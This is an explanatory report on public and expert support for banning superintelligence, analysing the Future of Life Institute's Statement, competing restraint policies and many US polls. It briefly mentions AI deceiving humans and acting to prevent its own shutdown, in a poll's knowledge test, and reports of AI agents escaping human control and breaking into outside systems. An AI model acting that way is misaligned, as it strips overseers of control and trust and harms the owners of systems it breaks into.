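# Public and expert support for prohibiting superintelligence, and how coalitions for AI restraint form

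## What does "prohibiting superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several technology companies say they want to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it until two conditions hold. AI scientists, religious leaders, former officials and celebrities signed the Statement. In September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban superintelligence. How much a prohibition would stop depends on how lawmakers define superintelligence and who decides whether the conditions hold, neither of which the Statement specifies.

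### Superintelligence and expert-level AI

Definitions of superintelligence agree that it would outperform humans but differ on how many tasks. The institute's introduction to the Statement, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". The difference would matter in a law, because a system could beat every human at most tasks well before it beat them at nearly all. A ban that used "most" would therefore take effect sooner.

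Pollsters tend to avoid the word "superintelligence". The institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults alongside the Statement, in which the polling firm Bryson Gillette used "superhuman AI" to mean the same thing. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) records that respondents first read that such systems "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing still better AI.

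Expert-level AI is a step below superintelligence. Bryson Gillette described it to respondents as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". Such a system could run a scientific project from start to finish without guidance, or diagnose patients as well as a specialist doctor. It is close to what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, draws the same contrast in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he says that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it.

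The two levels are hard to separate in policy because expert-level AI might build its own successor. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers think the step between them could take months or even weeks. Some advocates of a ban would therefore intervene at the lower level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that has long warned about superintelligence.

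Some surveys don't define their terms for respondents. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that this survey of US adults relied on people's own understanding of terms such as "artificial superintelligence", because experts and the public share no agreed meaning for many of them. Each answer therefore depends on what the respondent took the term to mean, which makes the results hard to compare with those from a question that defines the term.

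### The companies that aim to build it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been the most direct. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI does many things, but "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called it "almost certain" that the company would build superintelligence within another decade. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller company, advertises "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a video in July 2025. Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term" in its coverage. Meta's stated vision in *Personal Superintelligence* is to bring a personal version of it to everyone.

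Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for something that a ban might not cover. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" would specialise in particular fields and have limited autonomy. His leading example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult medical cases, where human doctors solve about 20 per cent at best. The Statement as worded would not cover a machine that far surpasses doctors at diagnosis but can do little else, because such a machine does not outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

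Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, though some avoid the word. MIRI wants a halt and so has reason to stress this, but the companies' own statements support his claim. By November 2026, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang also asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

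### What the Statement demands

In a single sentence, the Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would come first, and those who want to end it would have to show that both conditions had been met. It would apply to development, before any sale or use, and would not cover other kinds of AI. In regulatory terms this is a conditional ban, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

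Neither condition specifies how it would be measured, who would decide whether it had been met, or what threshold would apply. The scientific condition, for example, does not specify whose agreement counts (AI researchers alone, or also security specialists and social scientists) or whether "broad" means two-thirds of them or nearly all. AI has no body with authority comparable to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research and reports where scientists agree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main annual AI conferences, take on this role with the climate panel as a model, but acknowledges that AI researchers hold widely scattered views. Suleyman, whose company would be subject to the judgment, asks who would assess whether people will keep control of superintelligence, but does not give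 an answer.

The 2026 declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions in the 2025 text but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. In that case, only the 2025 wording would keep the prohibition in place.

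Public buy-in is even vaguer. The public might mean Americans, people in every country with a leading AI company, or everyone in the world. A government could gauge public consent through polls, a referendum or a vote of the legislature, and could treat 51 per cent as enough or require far more.

Critics objected to these gaps at once. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose exchanges with signatories Mowshowitz collected, argued that any workable version of the demand "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball countered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison justifies a public appeal that lacks detail, but it is less useful to legislators, who have to write the definitions. A commenter on Mowshowitz's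 post worried that the prohibition would last more or less forever, because no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met such conditions. Nobody can rule that out, because the text sets no standard for meeting them.

### Public opinion and expert opinion

The Statement makes scientific consensus and public buy-in separate conditions, so each needs its own evidence. Researchers know more than most citizens about whether developers will build superintelligence safely, which is largely a technical question, but they cannot consent to it on the public's behalf. Researchers might agree that a design was safe while most people still rejected it because they feared for their jobs or objected to machines being in charge. The public might also welcome a system that most researchers distrusted.

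Both conditions also concern how a prohibition would end, not whether people want one to begin. If researchers were evenly divided over whether superintelligence would be safe, there would be no broad consensus and the prohibition would stay under the Statement, yet half of those researchers might think it should never have existed. A survey that finds widespread doubt about safety is therefore only indirect evidence of support for a ban. Public dislike of superintelligence is also only indirect evidence, since a person can dislike the idea and also distrust any government with the power to forbid it.

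### From voluntary promises to a permanent ban

A ban is one of several ways to restrain AI development. The table sets them out from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | What it requires | What developers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Developers promise safety measures, and no law compels them | Anything, including breaking the promise |
| Mandatory standards | Developers must meet legal safety rules | Build more powerful AI that meets the rules |
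| Pacing | Companies or governments deliberately slow development | Build more powerful AI, but later |
| Pause | Developers halt work on more powerful AI for a time | Use existing AI, and resume when the pause ends |
| Conditional prohibition | The law forbids one kind of AI until stated conditions hold | Build other kinds, and the forbidden kind once the conditions hold |
| Permanent prohibition | The law forbids one kind of AI for good | Build other kinds |

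The lowest steps were still in dispute in October 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just joined a White House safety accord that has no means of enforcement. According to the Russian-language news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), 400 scientists from 34 countries called voluntary measures insufficient and asked for an international supervisory body, independent oversight of tests on powerful models, and the isolation of those models from outside networks during tests. All of these measures are compatible with building ever more capable AI.

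Pacing aims to slow the development of AI. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, regards such proposals as a start. After world leaders spoke about the AI race at the United Nations in September 2026, he welcomed their calls for pacing in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) and added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

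Some people support a stronger measure after rejecting a weaker one. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mowshowitz thought that letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but he signed the Statement in 2025. He could accept the prohibition, though it is nominally stronger, because it covers only projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence, while the pause would have stopped every more powerful model at once. Some politicians want both measures and list them as separate demands. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders did the same on the Senate floor on 2 December, as Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency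 On U.S. Senate Floor* reports.

In practice the distance between a pause and a conditional prohibition could shrink to nothing. Mowshowitz argued that if the Statement's critics are right to think superintelligence is years away, any reasonable version of the ban would barely touch AI development in the meantime. Scher and colleagues, who set out to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like as a treaty, reached a far more restrictive design. They measure training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a run uses:

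- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would forbid the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would work under monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would be free to proceed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so their proposed treaty would forbid new training at a scale that companies had already passed. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and keep any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips inside monitored facilities, potentially for decades. They deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence but expects ordinary AI progress to continue might well reject this version.

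### Terms used in surveys

In a random sample, the pollster picks people by chance from the whole population, so each person's probability of selection is known. An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, for example in how much they use technology. Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and similar traits. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured.

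The margin of error is how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people, as Bryson Gillette states, and 4.4 for a subgroup of 500. The formula assumes random selection and does not include error from leading questions. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and describes all of them as randomly selected, but a random sample of a panel represents the country only as far as the panel's members resemble the population.

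The form of the question also matters. In an agree/disagree question, respondents rate a single statement, such as "AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection" in MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*. In a forced choice, they pick between two policies, such as a ban on superintelligence and compulsory safety tests for it. When people rate policies one at a time, they can approve of several. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 per cent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. Those shares add up to 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both, and their answers do not show which they would choose if they could have only one.

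## Do people say yes when asked about banning superintelligence?

Most people say yes. In six US polls between September 2023 and September 2026, between 58 and 69 per cent of respondents opposed building superintelligence or wanted to hold it back. The questions differed, though, and only three of the polls asked about a legal ban. Most people appear to support a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe. It is harder to establish that most support a permanent ban, because the polls in which a majority backed one didn't offer a conditional ban as an alternative.

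### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. In total, 64 per cent opposed developing it now. Five per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, and about 11 per cent were content with normal business processes. The firm classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous.

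The 64 per cent, which the Future of Life Institute calls "a strong consensus", combines people with different aims. The 34 per cent who would accept superintelligence once it had passed a safety test hold roughly the Statement's position, while the other 30 per cent want more than the Statement asks for. Neither group necessarily wants a law. The options, as Bryson Gillette summarises them, concern whether anyone should develop the technology, and a respondent could object to it while hoping that companies would hold back voluntarily. Still, most respondents probably wanted the government involved, since 73 per cent supported heavy regulation in the same survey.

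Respondents objected somewhat less to expert-level AI. Fifty-seven per cent opposed developing it under current conditions; 17 per cent said it should never be developed, and 40 per cent wanted proof of safety first. For superhuman AI, total opposition was seven points higher and the share who said "never" was thirteen points higher.

Before asking respondents for these views on superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette gave them a description with six examples of what it could do, including making discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers and planning well enough to "outmaneuver human organizations". The description ended by saying that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents then rated individual benefits and risks as reasons for or against development. The highest-rated benefit was solving major scientific challenges, which 67 per cent called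 a good reason to go ahead. Among the risks, 66 per cent called human extinction a good reason not to, and the same share said so of AI that nobody could control.

Bryson Gillette's report places the overall verdict after the ratings of benefits and risks, so respondents had probably thought about extinction, abundance and the end of disease before they gave it. The list was balanced, with six benefits and six risks, and majorities accepted every item as a good reason. But few people consider superintelligence this carefully in everyday life. The 64 per cent is what Americans think after a short briefing, and without a comparison group that skipped it, nobody can tell how much the briefing changed their answers.

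The firm also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which capabilities on a list AI already has. Among those with 12 to 16 correct answers, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI now, compared with 64 per cent of those with eight to 11 and 49 per cent of those with seven or fewer. The lowest-scoring group was about 300 people, or 15 per cent of the sample, so its figure has a margin of error of nearly six points, but the gap between the top and bottom groups is far too wide to be due to chance.

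The link between test scores and opposition to superintelligence may not mean that people turn against it as they learn more about AI. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and fewer than half of respondents got either one right. Someone already alarmed about AI would be more likely to give those answers and so to score highly. Low scorers may also have paid less attention, since they were less likely than others to call anything a good reason, benefit or risk. Only 68 per cent of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91 per cent of high scorers.

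People who work with AI were more favourable to developing it. When Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches one at a time, 52 per cent of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, as did 46 per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 39 per cent of technology workers. Yet AI workers supported heavily regulated development most of all. That support must have exceeded 52 per cent, so at least a few of them said yes to both. The 52 per cent is a rough figure, because a national sample of 2,000 is unlikely to include many AI workers.

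People who claimed expertise answered differently from people who scored well on the test. Among self-described experts, 36 per cent expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15 per cent of high scorers and 31 per cent of low scorers. Some of the self-described experts may have overrated what they knew. Low scorers supported unrestricted development at the same rate as technology workers, 39 per cent.

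Two-thirds of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and about half expected it within five years. Respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop it. Technology companies came fourth overall, though low scorers put them first. These preferences partly answer whose judgement of safety the public would accept, which the Statement leaves open.

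### A question that copies the Statement

*AI Principles* (2026) gives the questions and totals from an online poll that put the Statement's demand, almost word for word, to 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Its file name includes "FLI", which suggests that the Future of Life Institute sponsored the poll. Respondents said whether they agreed that "Development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, "with strong public support". Forty-five per cent strongly agreed, 24 per cent somewhat agreed, 9 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent were not sure.

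This is the most direct measurement of support for a conditional prohibition. Its one important difference from the Statement is a looser condition, that superintelligence "can be done" safely rather than "will be done" safely. A voter who agreed might therefore expect the ban to end sooner than the Statement would allow.

The earlier questions probably raised support for the ban. Respondents had already chosen six times between a paragraph favouring human control, shared benefits or accountability and one favouring speed and light regulation. Each time, between 69 and 80 per cent chose the first. People who have just endorsed human control several times are likely to support a ban on machines that might escape it. The survey also didn't define superintelligence, which may be why almost a quarter of respondents were unsure.

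The prohibition drew the least agreement of the seven principles under the heading of keeping humans in charge. Eighty-three per cent agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, close to the 86 per cent who wanted a guaranteed off switch in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Seventy-seven per cent wanted independent oversight and a review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems.

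*AI Principles* gives a margin of error of 4.7 points. A random sample of about 435 people would have the same margin, but more than twice that many people took part. The margin is probably this wide because the responses were heavily weighted, which makes the estimate less precise. Even allowing for this margin, agreement is well above half.

### A pause and a permanent ban in one question

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules. Six days later Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal.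 According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 per cent among Republicans.

Voters had to accept or reject both measures together. A voter who wants a pause but would allow superintelligence once good safety rules exist could say yes to get the pause or no to avoid the permanent ban, and the result will not show which reason decided the vote. Someone who wants the ban but thinks a pause on other advanced AI goes too far could also vote either way. The 68 per cent measures support for the package, and support for the permanent ban alone could be higher or lower.

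Two earlier polls suggest that support for a ban alone is lower than support for the package. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults, conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The firm told them that some experts wanted a "temporary pause" on building AI that does better than people at most tasks, to last until there were stronger regulations. Sixty-seven per cent supported this and 16 per cent opposed it, so a pause on its own was about as popular in 2025 as the package was in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, while 30 per cent said "never" to superhuman AI. The package could therefore reach its level of support even if the ban were much less popular than the pause.

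Another possible explanation is that news about AI agents has increased support for a permanent ban since the earlier polls. Common Dreams describes a stream of reports in 2026 about agents that escaped human control and broke into outside computer systems. Pollsters would need to ask about the pause and the ban separately to decide between the two explanations.

Voters may also have pictured a narrower ban than the one in the bill. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover much of what pollsters call expert-level AI. The Future of Life Institute's respondents were less hostile to AI at that level.

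### Opposition to companies building it

Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, and the results appeared a month later, just before the midterm elections. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

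The difference between this 58 per cent and the 64 per cent the same firm found a year before is not evidence that opposition fell, because the polls used different samples and questions. The first sample represented all adults, and the second represented registered voters. The questions differed more than the samples did. The 64 per cent in 2025 included people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. The 2026 question asked whether they opposed the companies' plans outright, and those same people might well not have said they did.

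The mention of companies also matters. A voter who distrusts OpenAI or Meta could oppose their plans but accept a government laboratory pursuing the same goal. Another might dislike the companies' plans but dislike federal prohibitions even more. Opposition to the companies' plans is a reason to expect some support for a ban, but the poll did not measure that support.

### The polls that came before

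In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that researches and polls on advanced AI. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63 per cent wanted government regulation to actively prevent anyone from achieving superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says its 2025 survey was, to its knowledge, the first large public one specifically about US attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence.

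In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had already surveyed 2,444 US adults, a larger sample than the institute's. It asked about a pause on certain AI research, the risk of extinction, and how likely AI was to exceed human intelligence. Verasight's poll on pausing AI that outperforms humans also came two months before the institute's. The institute was therefore not the first to ask Americans whether to stop superintelligence, though it may well have been the first to devote a large survey to expert-level and superhuman AI and ask the same questions about both.

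The 2023 polls also show how opinion on superintelligence compared with opinion on AI in general. In that year's AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, asked about the pace of AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 per cent thought it was too fast, 30 per cent fine and 2.5 per cent too slow, while 19 per cent were uncertain. When the AI Policy Institute asked people what they would prefer, 72 per cent chose slowing down and 8 per cent chose speeding up. In a more detailed version of the question, 72 per cent again chose slowing down and 15 per cent chose speeding up.

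The share of voters who wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence in 2023 was larger than the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast. The samples and questions differ, but this difference is plausible, because someone can be content with the pace of today's AI and still not want a machine that surpasses everyone. The pattern seems to have lasted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most people who support a ban on superintelligence are not asking for an end to AI.

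### How the wordings compare

The table lists the six polls that asked about stopping or delaying AI that surpasses humans, in order of date.

| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes | Support for a legal ban with no stated way to end it |
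| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% for, 16% against | Support for a pause |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 5% as fast as possible | Preferred course of development, with no law specified |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree | Support for a conditional prohibition |
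| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against | Support for the two measures as a package |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Disapproval of the companies' plans |

The results are close together, but they don't show how opinion has changed since 2023, because no two of these pollsters asked the same question. Differences in wording could hide a real change of ten points or make it look as if opinion had shifted when it hadn't.

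Support for a permanent ban is best judged by comparing the AI Policy Institute's question with the Future of Life Institute's. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked voters only whether regulation should prevent superintelligence, and 63 per cent said it should. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute let respondents choose between "never" and "not until it is safe", and 64 per cent chose one of the two, split almost equally. Many of the people who agreed in 2023 would probably have chosen the conditional version if YouGov had offered it. The same may be true of the voters who backed the Sanders–Casar package. If both groups would split as the 2025 respondents did, about a third of Americans want superintelligence banned permanently, and roughly another third would lift the ban once they were satisfied that it was safe.

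## What do people choose when a ban competes with other policies?

Most American voters prefer safety rules to a ban, and a ban to no rules. The clearest evidence is a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Offered a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's or no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. That ban was much broader than a prohibition of superintelligence, and the institute did not test a narrower ban against standards.

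### The same ban with two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes the ban as making it illegal "for the time being" to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until further research had proved them safe. The no-regulation option would place no new requirements on developers and leave users with all the responsibility for illegal acts. The mandatory standards option, which the institute called "regulatory guardrails", would require companies to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced models.

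| What voters judged | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | 13% |
| "Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control" (paraphrased) | 82% agree, 8% disagree | 10% |

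Both pairs described the ban in almost the same words, and the margin of error was only 4.2 points, so the 42-point fall in support for the ban must come mainly from the change in the alternative. Voters could have held the same views in both cases, because someone who wants control over AI developers can pick the ban when it is the only control available and pick standards when those are available too.

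The institute notes a smaller number of respondents only for two unrelated questions, so the same voters probably answered all three forced choices. If so, at least 44 per cent preferred standards to both alternatives, because 78 per cent chose standards over no regulation and 66 per cent chose them over the ban. At most 21 per cent could have ranked the ban first, and at most 8 per cent could have ranked no regulation first.

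The AI Policy Institute concludes that the 63 per cent looks "like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This is right for most of those voters, since at least two-thirds of them did not choose the ban when they could have safety standards instead. But it does not describe the voters, about one in five of the total, who still wanted to halt all progress beyond today's systems when offered that choice, and they are a large minority for such a drastic policy.

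Republicans and Democrats differed less than they do on most kinds of regulation. Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation by 56 per cent to 24, and Democrats by 73 to 11. Support for the ban fell to 18 per cent among Republicans and 26 per cent among Democrats when the alternative was standards.

### What the standards option promised

The survey's description of mandatory standards made them very attractive. They would require guardrails that stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop AI from "evading human control". A voter who feared losing control of AI could read this as a promise that standards would solve the problem, and so see little reason to want a ban. Yet the AI Policy Institute's own report calls human control of advanced AI an unsolved problem. If companies could not meet the requirement, the government would have to relax it or stop them from building the system.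 The survey did not ask voters which they would prefer.

A strict standard can therefore come close to a conditional ban. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes another poll, in which voters chose among four approaches, from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty per cent chose mandated safety measures, under which companies could release a new model only after a government board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. If the board refused to certify any superintelligent system, nobody could lawfully release one, although companies could still build one in private.

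The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three forced choices in the table include no counterargument. They list the dangers that standards would prevent, without mentioning cost, slower innovation or any other reason to favour an unregulated industry. Other questions in the survey did include objections. When voters read that government testing might slow American AI and give officials too much influence over companies, 59 per cent supported it and 23 per cent opposed it. For a bill to require safety tests before release, also presented with objections, 71 per cent were in favour and 13 per cent against. Both had majority support, but these are different proposals, so the results don't show how much the objections reduced it.

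An independent survey had similar results. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties ended up supporting all five proposals.

The order of the institute's questions probably increased support for both the ban and the standards when each was paired with no regulation. In the published order, voters had already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and the loss of human control before they reached the forced choices, and most had just agreed that powerful AI needs an off switch. The order matters less for the choice between the ban and standards, because a frightened voter could pick either. The preference for standards over no regulation is too large for question order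 alone to explain. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a similar margin, 81 per cent to 6, in states with competitive Senate races.

The institute's results for young people are more doubtful. It recruited from opt-in panels, and only 41 per cent of its voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Pollsters who used random samples or panels recruited at random found the opposite pattern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and older, in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from October 2026. The questions differ, and not every young adult is a likely voter, but the institute's panel may still have contained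 too many young people who were enthusiastic about AI. Such an error could shift the overall totals by a few points but would not reverse a lead of 66 to 21.

### Why 82 per cent would hold back AI smarter than humans

Eighty-two per cent of voters said companies should not yet build AI smarter than humans, but 66 per cent chose standards over a ban. These results seem contradictory, because both the first position and the ban would hold developers back until someone had shown that it was safe to go on. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 48 per cent did both.

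Those voters can be consistent, because the two questions are about different restrictions. A ban on everything more powerful than today's systems would stop the next version of every leading chatbot, even if it were only a little better at writing code or reading X-rays. The statement covers only machines smarter than humans. A voter would agree with the statement and reject the ban if they wanted better medical AI next year, under safety rules, but no superintelligence until companies can control it.

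The statement also calls for less government action. It says what companies "should not" do and mentions no law or penalty, so a voter who dislikes federal prohibitions can accept it. It leaves the companies to demonstrate control, whereas the October 2025 Statement would require scientific consensus and public buy-in. *AI Principles* asked likely voters about nearly all of the October demand, including the word "prohibited", and 69 per cent agreed. The looser condition and the lack of a legal ban may explain part of the 13-point difference, although the samples and the surrounding questions also differed.

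The format raises agreement further. Voters could agree that companies should wait without giving anything up, but they had to turn down standards to choose the ban. People also tend to agree with a pollster's statement, especially when they have no settled view. If the institute had asked voters to accept or reject its ban on more powerful systems without naming an alternative, many more than 21 per cent would probably have accepted it, just as almost two-thirds accepted a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025).

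To find out how much each difference matters, a pollster would need to change one at a time. The most useful test would give people a choice between a ban on AI smarter than humans and the same mandatory standards. This ban would probably get more than 21 per cent, because people could still have the ordinary improvements they want from AI. It might still lose, because voters would again be promised that the standards would keep AI under human control without forbidding anything.

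### A ban on local data centres

The institute ran a similar test on data centres, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run AI. When voters chose between keeping new data centres out of their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57 per cent chose to keep them out and 21 per cent chose to allow them. When the second option included AI guardrails, support for keeping them out fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose to allow them.

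The wording of the ban was identical both times, so the 19-point fall is again due to the alternative. Besides safety measures, the guardrails in this question could include transparency rules and job protections such as retraining for workers, which also gave people worried about employment a reason to switch. Support for the local ban fell by similar amounts in both parties, from 63 to 44 per cent among Democrats and from 49 to 29 per cent among Republicans.

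The data centre ban kept two-thirds of its supporters, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. This is probably because AI guardrails address fears about what the computers might do, but not a data centre's noise or demand for electricity.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that the same facility draws "majority support" once it has guardrails. When the alternative was a local ban, 47 per cent supported the facility with guardrails, which was more than supported the ban but less than a majority. When the choice was between data centres with and without guardrails, 73 per cent chose guardrails, but voters could not choose to have no data centre.

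Opposition is even higher when a poll question names no alternative. The Pulse of NH reports that in the poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and more opposed building them in their own communities. Some of those people would probably accept a data centre on the right terms, but the institute's results suggest that a substantial minority would still refuse.

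### Slowing down or stopping

Polls about the speed of AI development also find more support for slowing it than for stopping it. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI development down and very few wanted to stop it, even though most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But the question was about AI development in general, and people who only want that slowed may still want superintelligence banned.

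Reuters and Ipsos finished a poll of 1,277 adults two days later. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Supporters of a slowdown therefore outnumbered opponents by about four to one, though nearly a third of respondents were unsure or did not answer. The timing may have raised support, since 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and stricter oversight.

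*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Of 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too quickly". Because the question was about speed, people who gave that answer might want anything from safety standards to a permanent ban.

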